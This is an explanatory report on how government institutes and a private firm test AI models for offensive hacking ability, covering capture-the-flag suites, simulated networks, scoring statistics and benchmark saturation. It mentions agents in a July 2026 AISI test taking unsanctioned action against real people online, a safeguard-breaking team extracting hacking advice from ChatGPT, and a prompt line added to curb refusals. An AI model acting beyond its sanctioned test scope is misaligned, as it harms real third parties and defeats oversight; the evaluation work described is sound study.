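# How outside evaluators test AI models for offensive hacking ability: capture-the-flag tasks, long-horizon scenarios and their limits

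## What outside evaluators test and why

Offensive cyber evaluation tests how well AI models can attack computer systems. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests, and since 2023 a few outside bodies have too, often before a model's release. They want to know how much of a real attack a model could carry out, or help someone carry out, without its safeguards, which are the refusals, filters and account checks that limit what the public can get from it. Evaluators can't test this by having a model attack a working company, so they use substitutes, ranging from written questions to simulated office networks and off-the-shelf phones. Readers need to know which substitute produced a score to interpret it.

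### The evaluators and their access

Much of the published evidence comes from two government institutes and one firm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it in November 2023 under its original name, the AI Safety Institute. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. Its American counterpart will get about $10 million in 2026, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

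Leading developers give AISI their models before release. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and withheld it from the public for fear of what it could do to computer networks, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes the arrangement as dependent on developers' goodwill and under threat. The extent of AISI's access is also a little unclear. AISI claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but The New York Times reported that AISI's researchers do not learn how the top models are trained.

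The American institute has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. By October 2026 it had taken the name in the title of NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which describes its job as leading unclassified tests of capabilities such as hacking. Its evaluations from June 2025 to the summer of 2026 were published under the name CAISI, and earlier ones under US AISI.

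CAISI's access also comes from voluntary agreements. Those with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

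There is now also a classified track. In June 2026, the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directed federal agencies to build a secret benchmarking process for models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order expressly bars using these provisions to create a mandatory licence. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported in early August that the details were final, but a month later *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News) noted that the White House had still not published them. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the classified tests with the public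 ones.

Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is a private company that writes its own hacking tests and runs them on developers' models. It names OpenAI and Anthropic as partners in *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, and Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reports that it also works with governments. Some of its findings appear in system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models, such as OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini. It publishes others under its own name. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular thanks OpenAI for its commitment to testing and concludes that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. This is some evidence that working closely with the developer has not made Irregular lenient, though it still needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model.

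The institutes post their results on their own websites, sometimes jointly. One joint report, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), evaluates a Chinese model. But The New York Times reported that AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies.

### The stages of an intrusion

An attack on a network is a sequence of steps, and most tests cover only part of it. The attacker begins with reconnaissance, studying the target to learn what machines and software it has. Next comes initial access, the first way in, perhaps through a flaw in a web server or a stolen password. The attacker then secures a foothold to keep that access, and collects more passwords or keys. Privilege escalation turns a limited account into one with an administrator's powers. In lateral movement, the attacker goes from the first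 machine to others until reaching the objective, which is either data to steal or control of the system that governs every account in the organisation. These steps roughly follow the seven-stage list in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the consultancy Booz Allen. Other lists divide the sequence a little differently.

### Agents, scaffolds and token budgets

A language model produces only text, so to attack anything it needs software that turns the text into commands. Evaluators call that software the scaffold. The model and its scaffold together make an agent. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines an agent similarly, as at least one model plus scaffolding that equips it with tools.

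US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described how the scaffold works in their joint report on OpenAI's o1 model. The scaffold sends the model a prompt containing the task, a description of the available tools and a record of every step so far. It extracts a command from the model's reply, runs it in a sealed-off Linux environment, adds the output to the record and sends the updated prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model reaches the goal or a set limit. For the hacking tasks, the tools included a command line, a Python interpreter, file editing and Ghidra, a program that translates compiled software into readable code.

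The size of the allowance matters. In the American half of the o1 tests, it was 100 messages per attempt, with one tool call in each. AISI's more recent tests set a token budget, which caps the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the budget per attempt was up to 2.5 million tokens for the easier puzzles, 50 million for the harder ones and 100 million for the simulated networks. Mythos Preview was still making progress at the 100 million limit.

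A published score reflects the model, scaffold and budget together. The early version of o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so staff at both institutes had to rewrite prompts and add simple ways to recover from errors before they could measure its hacking ability.

### The ladder of instruments

Evaluators' instruments form a rough ladder, in order of how closely each resembles a real attack.

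| Instrument | What the model faces | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Written questions, or a chat with an expert | A measure of what the model knows about attacking |
| Capture-the-flag tasks and atomic challenges | A small, self-contained target and a single goal, such as finding a hidden string (the "flag") | The model has to act on what it knows |
| Long-horizon scenarios and cyber ranges | Many dependent steps, often across a simulated network of several machines | Planning, and recovery from dead ends |
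| Real systems | Current software and devices with no planted weakness | No designer has guaranteed that a way in exists |
| Defended systems | Well-protected targets, or networks where someone watches and responds | Protections that block known routes, and a price for being noticed |

AISI says that since 2023 it has moved from chat-based probing to capture-the-flag tasks and then to simulated attacks of many steps. According to its list of publications, it had begun testing models before their release by February 2024, published its first technical results, including cyber tests, that May, and wrote up its lessons from question-and-answer tests in September. By December 2024 it was running 47 capture-the-flag tasks on o1, including 32 private ones of its own. It published results from its first two cyber ranges in early 2026. Irregular describes the field as developing in the same order,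 from multiple-choice questions to competition puzzles, single-skill tasks and then scenarios.

A high score on isolated skills is weak evidence that a model can carry out a whole attack, because the chance of failure grows with each added step. Suppose a model gets each step right 90% of the time, the steps succeed or fail independently, and it can't retry. It will finish a ten-step attack about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). One of AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human an estimated 20 hours. On the same assumptions, the model would finish it about 3% of the time. Agents can retry in practice, so these figures underestimate their chances.

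A model tested on real systems doesn't know whether a solution exists, as it does in every less realistic kind of test. Irregular's suite of real-system tests, FrontierCyber, gives the model a security objective on current software or hardware, with no planted route to it. Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of its 22 atomic challenges at least once but only 86 of the 226 in FrontierCyber. More realistic challenges aren't always harder, though. The same model succeeded on 63% of the FrontierCyber challenges that Irregular had graded as easy, but in only 52% of its attempts at the atomic challenges on evasion. The two figures may not count attempts in the same way.

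The most demanding tests are also the newest. In its Mythos Preview evaluation, AISI acknowledged that its ranges had no active defenders and that models were not penalized for setting off alarms. It listed ranges with monitoring and live incident response as future work. David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, told Axios in July 2026 that the field was "very far away" from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. Slater has an interest in calling existing tests inadequate because his company sells AI-driven attack testing. His criticism is also weaker now that GPT-6 Astra has found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely deployed software, but it holds up better for networks with human defenders.

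### Why the safeguards come off

Evaluators measure capability and safeguards separately, mainly because a model that refuses to attack a test machine scores zero regardless of its skill. As a "trusted testing partner", AISI can switch off the filters that developers put around their models to block cyber misuse. Developers also frequently supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. AISI has also given agents access to the open internet because a human attacker would have it, as its *Incident Report* (2026) explains.

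Safeguards also fail. AISI has a separate team that tries to break them, and The New York Times reported that in the spring of 2026 this team took about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. If a determined person can get past the filters that quickly, evaluators need to know what the model can do without them. Some uses, such as a developer's internal research, never go through the public filters.

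Permissive testing is itself risky. In July 2026, agents in an AISI cyber test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations online. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced the return of most evaluation work under tighter internet controls.

Results obtained this way overstate what an ordinary customer could get from the released product, and tests on a network without defenders overstate what the model could do to a well-run company. The results can also understate the model's ability. US AISI and UK AISI had o1 for a limited period, tried few agent designs and spent far less on each task than a human expert's time would have cost. Users with months to experiment will probably find better methods.

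Nearly all of these tests measure what an agent does alone, but a person working with a model may get further than either would alone. The o1 report acknowledged that automated tests are a limited guide to how real attackers would use a model, and UK AISI planned studies with human participants to address this. There is still no settled way to measure "uplift", the added ability a person gains from using a model. NIST is taking public comments until February 2027 on draft practices for measuring it.

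### Why developers want outside testers

Sunak said he created AISI because companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". Developers have more practical reasons for wanting outside tests.

Outside evaluators can provide expertise that AI developers may lack. Specialists from the NSA and from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US civilian cyber-defence body, read o1's attempts and judged how realistic the tasks were. Evaluators can also provide private tasks that the model has not seen. Public puzzles and their solutions circulate online and can end up in a model's training data, where they inflate its score. Private tasks lower that risk. Outside testing can also give developers early warning of problems. Both institutes gave OpenAI their initial findings before o1's release. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's safeguard-breaking team, told The New York Times that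 companies strengthen their systems in response to what his team finds.

Developers also need evidence for decisions they have already promised to make. OpenAI, for instance, classifies its models by cyber ability and has placed GPT-6 Astra at its "Critical" level, which it describes as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Outside test results can support such a classification or cast doubt on it.

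Outside evaluators do not decide whether a model is released. US AISI and UK AISI warned against reading their findings on o1 as a sign that the model was safe or appropriate to release. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also states that it is not intended to impose requirements on developers.

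## Capture-the-flag tasks and atomic challenges

Capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks come from competitions in which teams race to break into small targets built for the purpose. A team proves it broke in by producing the hidden flag. Evaluators borrowed the format for AI models because a program can check the result. Irregular's atomic challenges work in much the same way but are private.

### One task from start to finish

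Suppose an evaluator writes a task around the website of a fictional village library, where readers log in to see which books they have borrowed. The site checks that a visitor has logged in, but not that the list they request is their own. The evaluator puts the flag in the librarian's list.

The evaluator first builds a sandbox. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a public suite of CTF tasks, used separate containers, which are sealed-off miniature computers, on a shared private network. In the library task, one container would run the website. The agent would work in the other, which would have a version of Linux that comes with common security tools. The agent might also get a copy of the website's code to study. In Cybench's worked example, the copy has a dummy flag in place of the real one on the live server, so the agent has to carry out the attack as well as understand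 it.

The agent then receives a prompt with the address of the site, a list of the supplied files and the goal of capturing the flag. For this task, the prompt would also include an ordinary reader's password. The wording can affect whether a model refuses the task. When some models refused their early prompts on ethical grounds, Zhang and colleagues added a line telling the agent that it was an expert taking part in a cybersecurity challenge. After that, only two of the eight models they tested ever refused.

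The agent then works in the loop described earlier. It might list the files, open the code that handles loans and notice the missing check. It would then log in to the live site as the reader and ask for the librarian's list. A careless agent might find the dummy flag in the copied code, submit it and fail.

Cybench's standard agent gave the model 15 rounds to finish a task. Before each command, the model wrote a reflection on the last result, a plan, its reasoning and a log of its progress. It saw only the original prompt and the last three rounds, so it would lose anything older that it hadn't copied into its log.

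Capture-the-flag tasks are simple to score. Cybench gives one point if the agent submits the correct flag or the flag appears in a command's output, and zero otherwise. Irregular counts a run as a success if the flag appears anywhere in the model's commands, their output or its replies. Its flags are usually random characters, which a model can't guess. Irregular prefers this method to expert marking because models often mention the right technique and then switch to another, and an expert would have to decide how much credit to give.

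A flag doesn't prove that the model took the intended route, though. If the evaluator had left the librarian's password in a stray file, an agent could log in with it and score full marks without noticing the missing check, so some designers add a second test. ExploitGym, a public benchmark built from known software flaws, uses an AI judge to confirm that each successful attack exploited the intended flaw, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

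Broken tasks cause the opposite error, because every model scores zero on a task whose server never starts. Zhang and colleagues wrote a solution script for each task and ran the scripts automatically to confirm the tasks were solvable.

### Three suites and their measures of difficulty

Cybench has 40 tasks from four competitions held between 2022 and 2024, all aimed at professionals. They cover cryptography, web security, forensics, exploiting running programs, reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does) and a miscellaneous category. Some use flaws found in real software.

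Zhang and colleagues measured a task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it in the original competition. These times ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes and predicted the models' results well. At least one of the eight models solved 73% of the tasks that had taken people 11 minutes or less. Without hints, none solved a task that had taken longer.

Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* describes problems that the measure still has. Teams choose which task to try first, and some are asleep when a competition opens. The recorded time may include waiting for a slow computation to finish. Competitions also attract teams of different strength, so their times may not be comparable.

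Because 2024 models failed most of the tasks outright, Zhang and colleagues also broke each task into subtasks, which are questions that lead towards the flag. For the library, these might be "Which file handles loans?", "Which check is missing?" and finally "What is the flag?" Each model then gets three scores: the share of tasks solved without the questions, the share solved with them, and the average share of questions answered correctly.

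OpenAI's o1-preview answered 46.8% of the questions, more than any other model, but solved only 10% of the tasks with or without them. It could evidently do many of the individual steps but not combine them into a full solution. The questions helped GPT-4o, which went from five tasks solved to seven, but not Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which went from seven to six. Each of the 40 tasks is worth 2.5 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

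AISI's suite is larger, having grown from the 47 tasks used on o1 to 95. AISI calls it the "narrow" suite to distinguish it from its simulated networks. The tasks fall into four tiers: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, apprentice tasks call for a person with less than a year of experience, and expert tasks typically call for someone with ten years or more.

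AISI also assigns each task a completion time for a human expert. It timed people on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The longest task takes 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. These times are a rough guide to how hard a task is for models, since models do poorly on some tasks that people finish quickly but easily complete others that people find difficult.

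In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on the expert tier and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview averaged 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI built its advanced tasks with two security firms, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular, so when AISI and Irregular reach similar conclusions about a model, their evidence is not entirely independent.

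Irregular's own atomic suite covers three domains:

- **Network attack simulation** gives the model an objective among several simulated devices, such as firewalls and file servers. The model has to map the network and adjust as circumstances change.
- **Vulnerability research and exploitation** tests whether it can find a flaw in a piece of software and write a working attack on it. It includes reverse engineering and cryptography.
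- **Evasion** requires it to complete a task without alerting security software.

Irregular sorts its challenges into five levels of difficulty, from "strawman", which tests little more than following simple instructions, to "expert". The levels come from a scoring system called SOLVE. A person who knows the solution rates how hard it is to read the code, find the flaw and exploit it, and how much specialist knowledge this takes. A formula turns the ratings into a score from 0 to 10, which is close to the rating of the hardest part. SOLVE is far cheaper than holding a competition because nobody has to attempt the task.

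Irregular tested SOLVE on 16 tasks from DownUnderCTF 2023, an Australian competition that more than 2,000 teams entered. The scores accounted for 83% of the variation in how many teams solved a task and 72% of the variation in first solve times, both on logarithmic scales. That is a good fit, but on a small sample. Irregular also acknowledges that two experts may score the same task differently. The published version of SOLVE doesn't cover network attack simulations, so it is unclear what "hard" means there.

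### Contamination and the price of secrecy

Public tasks suffer from contamination: as noted earlier, their solutions can end up in a model's training data and inflate its score.

Zhang and colleagues cite a case from another suite, which New York University researchers built from an annual student competition. A version of Claude 3 beat the median human score on the 2022 finals but scored no points on the 2023 finals, which took place after its training data ended. The 2023 tasks may also have been harder, but a fall from above the median to zero is hard to explain by that alone.

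Cybench uses recent tasks to limit contamination. Nearly half were released after December 2023, the training cutoff for all but one of the tested models. This protection is temporary because every new model has more recent training data. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* includes a chart of Cybench scores that lowers some older models' results to correct for contamination.

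Memory can help a model even when it hasn't seen the answer to the task itself. In one test OpenAI describes, GPT-6 Astra had to exploit a known flaw in a browser component and failed. It then recalled a different published flaw from the following year in the same software and used that to break in. OpenAI warns that Astra's perfect score on that benchmark may therefore be inflated.

Irregular writes most of its challenges in-house, keeps their designs private and publishes only aggregate results, so that models can't have memorised the solutions from the internet. A model may still recognise a familiar type of flaw, but human experts do too, and this is part of the skill.

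Outsiders can't check private test suites for mistakes. With a public one like Cybench, anyone can download it, rerun it and read the task descriptions to look for errors. When OpenAI used SEC-bench Pro, a public benchmark on finding flaws in browser components, it found that the automatic grader could not reliably identify which flaw a model had triggered. OpenAI built a better grader and told the benchmark's maintainer. A similar fault in a private suite could remain for years unless its owner or a developer noticed it. Readers of Irregular's reports also can't check whether challenges labeled "hard" are actually difficult.

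Evaluators need both public and private suites so that they can compare a model's results on the two. If a model does well on public tasks and poorly on private ones of similar difficulty, contamination is an obvious possible explanation.

### Average success and "solved at least once"

Models can behave differently on each attempt, so evaluators run each task several times. AISI gives recent models five attempts per task. Evaluators commonly report the results in two ways, which can give very different impressions of the same model.

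The average success rate is the share of all attempts that succeed. The other measure counts the tasks that the model solved at least once. To see how they relate, let *p* be the chance that a model solves a particular task on one attempt. It fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, it fails all *k* of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so its chance of at least one success is

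1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of solving it at least once in ten attempts. If it had that same 10% chance on every task in a suite of 22, its average success rate would be 10%, and it would be expected to solve about 14 of the 22 at least once. Both numbers would be accurate, but reporting "14 of 22" would make the model seem much stronger.

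The formula applies to one task at a time. It can't convert a suite's average success rate into a count of solved tasks, because the average doesn't show how the successes are spread across tasks. A model that averages 50% might solve half the tasks every time and the other half never, so more attempts wouldn't increase the number solved. If it instead had an even chance on every task, five attempts at each would solve about 97% of them.

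Cybench shows that the number of attempts allowed can change how models rank. With one attempt per task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved seven tasks and GPT-4o solved five. With three attempts per task and only the best one counted, both solved seven.

Whether it matters more that a model succeeds at least once or that it succeeds consistently depends on the attack. Someone looking for a flaw in software on their own computer can try a hundred times, and one success is enough. In a live network, each failed attempt may raise an alarm. Failed attempts also cost money, and at a 10% success rate an attacker needs ten attempts on average for each success. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) cites both cost and the risk of detection as reasons to measure how consistently a model succeeds. GPT-5 lacked this consistency in 2025, when Irregular saw it identify the right approach in some challenges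 and then fail to act on it.

### Irregular's 2026 results

Irregular reported results on atomic challenges for OpenAI's models twice in the summer of 2026. The first set, in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, compared Sol with GPT-5.5, and OpenAI's system card included the same figures in June. The second set compared Sol with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September.

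| Results | Model | Solved at least once | Average, network attack simulation | Average, vulnerability research and exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-5.5 | 22 of 22 | 100% | 92% |
| First | GPT-5.6 Sol | 22 of 22 | 98% | 91% |
| Second | GPT-5.6 Sol | Not given | 94% | 85% |
| Second | GPT-6 Astra | 20 of 22 | 100% | 100% |

In the table, Astra solved fewer challenges than Sol had, even though Astra is the stronger model. Sol's own averages also dropped unexpectedly between the two reports.

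Astra's average of 100% in those two domains means that it succeeded on every attempt, so both of its unsolved challenges must have been in evasion, where models are much less reliable and luck matters more. A model that solves a challenge 10% of the time has about a 35% chance of failing all ten attempts. Sol and Astra could therefore be nearly equal in evasion, even though Sol solved every challenge and Astra missed two.

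The challenges may also have changed. Irregular described the first 22 as its medium and hard ones but does not give a difficulty level for the 22 in the later report.

Neither Irregular nor OpenAI explains why Sol's averages fell. The drop may be due to chance. Irregular doesn't state how many attempts it made, but if it made 80 in vulnerability research, a fall from 91% to 85% would mean about five fewer successes, which could easily be luck. Irregular may also have changed some challenges or the agent software, or tested a different version of Sol. OpenAI says in its September card that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions of those models, though it doesn't connect this to Irregular's results.

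A setup that made Sol weaker on all tasks seems less likely. Between the same two reports, Sol went from solving 19 of 197 challenges to 34 of 226 on FrontierCyber, Irregular's tests on real systems. That isn't conclusive, since the set of challenges had grown.

AISI's results have shifted by a similar amount. It first reported that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at its expert tier, but the later comparison with GPT-5.5 put the figure at 68.6%. Comparisons are safest between models in the same report. In vulnerability research, for example, Astra leads Sol by 15 points in the second set of figures, but the lead would shrink to nine if Astra's score were compared with Sol's earlier one.

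### What the tasks cover

Small tasks are good for isolating a skill. If a model finds the flaw in a program but can't write a working attack, the evaluator learns where it got stuck, which is harder to tell from a failed attack of thirty steps. Small tasks are also easy to repeat, so an evaluator can estimate how reliable a model is. Provided that its scaffold was working properly, a model that can't exploit a planted flaw in a small program, with the right tools and nobody trying to stop it, is unlikely to do better inside a company's network.

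Success is harder to interpret, because the designer has already done part of the attacker's job. In the library task, the designer chose the target, made sure it had a flaw and supplied a working login. The agent had little code to read and could keep guessing wrong until it reached its limit. Irregular calls competition-style tasks "often unrealistic", and its account of SOLVE contrasts a competition task of 50 lines of code with a flaw buried in 50,000 lines. Real intruders must also decide which of many machines to attack and recognise when an approach is hopeless.

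These tasks overlap with larger tests. Zhang and colleagues describe some competition tasks as highly accurate simulations of professional hacking, and Irregular's network simulations require several skills at once. But AISI says its narrow suite covers only some of the abilities that matter in real attacks.

Some of the lost realism is deliberate. In its vulnerability challenges, Irregular closes off alternative routes, such as logging in with a stolen password, so that a model can't pass without finding a flaw in the software. But a real attacker would use the password, and a model's judgement about when to do so is part of what makes it dangerous.

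In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.5 solved every atomic challenge, and some of the tasks it completed required niche knowledge that most expert operators lack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* still advises readers to treat the results as a measure of "assisted reasoning" and not of how well the model would do in a real attack.

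## How a test suite saturates

Evaluators call a test saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. GPT-5.5 solved all 22 of Irregular's medium and hard atomic challenges, so those challenges can't measure any further improvement in later models.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a test saturated when the best models' scores are too close together to tell apart statistically and are also near the highest score that any model seems able to reach. If scores bunch together lower down, the paper calls this stagnation, since a better model may still pull away. It found saturation in 29 of 60 widely used language-model tests, more often in the older ones. Keeping test data private made little difference, though only four of the 60 tests were private. Private data protects a suite against memorised answers, but the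 suite can still saturate as models get better at the tasks.

A saturated test can make it look as if models have stopped improving. Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026) tests how well models find and patch security flaws. In early November 2026, its top nine models all scored between 74.6% and 80.4%, although one cost 5 cents per test and another more than $5. The remaining fifth of the test may be very hard, or some of its tasks may be faulty, but the scores don't show which. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found faulty tasks in CyberGym, a public benchmark of 1,507 past flaws in open-source software. About 5% of the task descriptions were too vague, so Epoch treated 95% as the highest possible score.

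### Why high scores carry little information

Exam designers met this problem long before AI evaluators did, and they describe it with a logistic model. In its simplest form, the chance *p* that a model solves a task depends only on the gap between the model's ability, *θ*, and the task's difficulty, *b*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *b*)))

When ability equals difficulty, *p* is 50%. Each further unit of ability multiplies the odds of success, *p* / (1 − *p*), by about 2.7.

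The information one attempt gives about ability depends on how quickly the success rate *p* rises with ability and on how noisy the outcome is. It equals the square of that slope divided by the variance of the outcome. In this model the slope and the variance are both *p*(1 − *p*), so the information is also *p*(1 − *p*). Fuller versions of the model multiply this by a constant for each task.

The product of the success and failure rates is 0.25 when the success rate is 50% and about 0.02 when it is 98%. An evaluator therefore needs about 13 attempts at tasks a model solves 98% of the time to learn as much as from one attempt at a task it solves half the time. Adding this product across all attempts gives the total information, and the standard error of the estimated ability is one divided by the square root of that total. For 40 tasks with one attempt each, the standard error is 0.32 units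 at a 50% success rate and 1.13 units at 98%. In odds, the typical error grows from a factor of 1.4 to a factor of 3.

Akhtar and colleagues estimate a score's standard error from *s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the score. This error shrinks as *s* approaches 100%, so a score of 98% looks very precise. But the gap between the scores of two models of slightly different ability shrinks faster, in proportion to *s*(1 − *s*) rather than its square root, so near 100% the error becomes larger than the gap.

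Suppose two models each attempt 40 equally difficult tasks once. Model A's odds of solving each task are 49 to 1, a 98% chance. Model B's odds are twenty times higher, at 980 to 1. The evaluator then gives both models 40 harder tasks, on which each model's odds are 220 times lower.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving each easy task | 98% | 99.9% |
| Expected number solved out of 40 easy tasks | 39.2 | 39.96 |
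| Chance of a perfect score on the easy tasks | 45% | 96% |
| Chance of solving each hard task | 18% | 82% |
| Expected number solved out of 40 hard tasks | 7.3 | 32.7 |

There is a 43% chance that both models get a perfect score on the easy tasks, in which case the evaluator would report a tie. The difference between the models would be obvious on the hard tasks.

### Cybench from 2024 to 2026

Zhang and colleagues described Cybench as "intended to remain relevant for years to come". Their best result without hints in 2024 was 20%, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three attempts per task. According to Irregular, most models stayed below 25% through late 2024. Scores then rose steeply in the second half of 2025, and the best reached 82% that November.

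By April 2026, Cybench scores had no room left to rise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports results on 35 of the 40 tasks, with five omitted because of infrastructure constraints. The model had ten attempts at each task and succeeded in all 350. Anthropic concluded that Cybench was "no longer sufficiently informative of current frontier model capabilities".

Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's strongest model before Mythos Preview, had already scored 100% on Cybench over 30 attempts per task, according to Anthropic's chart of the results. Sonnet 4.6 scored 96% and the older Opus 4.5 scored 89%. In February, Anthropic wrote in Opus 4.6's card that the model "has saturated all of our current cyber evaluations" (quoted by lifearchitect, 2026, in *The Memo*).

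Cybench thus scored Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview equally, but another test in the same card showed a large gap between them, which makes them a real example of A and B. Anthropic removed some of the Firefox browser's protections, gave each model a set of crashes in its code, and asked the model to turn them into working attacks. Opus 4.6 could exploit only one of the underlying flaws, and not reliably, while Mythos Preview exploited four.

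Anthropic also found that its grader had marked some correct Cybench answers as wrong, so its new figures may not match its earlier ones. A few such mistakes hardly matter when the best model scores 20%, but near 100% they can account for the entire gap between two models.

Some of the rise in Cybench scores might come from memorised solutions, since the challenges are public. But scores also rose on Irregular's private challenges, which memorisation can't explain. The best models' average on the hard tier went from near zero in mid-2025 to roughly 60% by late autumn. Agent software improved over the same period, so the gain isn't all due to the models, but AI systems clearly got much better at this kind of task.

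Some testers gave up on public benchmarks even earlier. David Slater of Armadin told Axios that his company had judged them "totally saturated" by the last quarter of 2025, after its agents, which had extra training and help from human experts, beat every one within four weeks. That verdict was a little premature for models without such help, since the best published Cybench score that November was still 18 points below the maximum.

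### AISI's expert tier

AISI's suite has lasted longer because it includes harder tasks. According to AISI, models completed apprentice tasks just over 10% of the time in early 2024 and 50% of the time by late 2025. The Decoder reports that every frontier model has fully solved the basic tasks since at least February 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 99% on the practitioner tier. That leaves the expert tier, where no model had completed a task before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts there.

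Chance alone could explain why Mythos Preview fell from 73% to 68.6% in AISI's next report and why GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher there, at 71.4%. The Decoder quotes four expert-tier scores from that report, and all four match whole numbers of successes out of 105, which suggests 21 tasks with five attempts each. If so, GPT-5.5 succeeded 75 times and Mythos Preview 72 times, down from 77 in the earlier test. With 105 independent attempts, the standard error of a score near 70% is about 4.5 points, so repeating the test could easily produce 72 successes instead of 77.

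AISI may also have changed the tasks. If the tier had 20 tasks at first and AISI added one that Mythos Preview always failed, the score would drop by about 3.5 points. A different version of the model is a less likely cause, because the newer version AISI later received did better on its cyber tests.

Mythos Preview had two versions, which helps explain why GPT-5.5 looked equal to it. Epoch AI points out that some evaluators tested an early version, which was close to GPT-5.5 in ability, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one in April. AISI's comparison probably used the early version, since it repeats that version's results on the simulated networks.

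The expert tier still separated GPT-5.5 from its predecessor GPT-5.4, which scored 52.4%. The 19-point gap is about three times its standard error. But the tier can be saturated even at a score around 70%. A model that always solves 15 of 21 tasks and never solves the other six also averages 71.4%. Each task's solve rate *p* is then 100% or 0%, so *p*(1 − *p*) is zero, and a somewhat better model might get exactly the same score.

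### Time horizons

AISI also uses the suite to estimate how fast models are improving. It converts each model's results into a time horizon, which is how long a task would take a human expert if the model can complete it with a given probability. The method comes from METR, a research non-profit that applies it mainly to software engineering.

Each task first needs a human completion time. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR uses the geometric mean time of the people who succeeded. This leaves out anyone who gave up, so it may make the hardest tasks look shorter than they are. Many of AISI's times are experts' estimates.

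The evaluator then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses the chosen success rate. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes the procedure in these terms. The usual curve is logistic:

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a human needs for the task, and *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The slope *β* measures how sharply the success rate falls each time task length doubles. The formula is the exam designers' model with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty.

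An 80% horizon is shorter than a 50% horizon. Setting *P* to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives *h* × 2^(−1.39/*β*). If *β* is 0.7, the 80% horizon is about a quarter of the 50% horizon. A model that succeeds half the time on four-hour tasks would then succeed about 80% of the time on one-hour tasks.

AISI reports the 80% horizon and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which lowers the scores of recent models but keeps results comparable over time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes under this limit. In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. In a year, the horizon would grow by a factor of 2.8 at the earlier rate and 5.9 at the later one.

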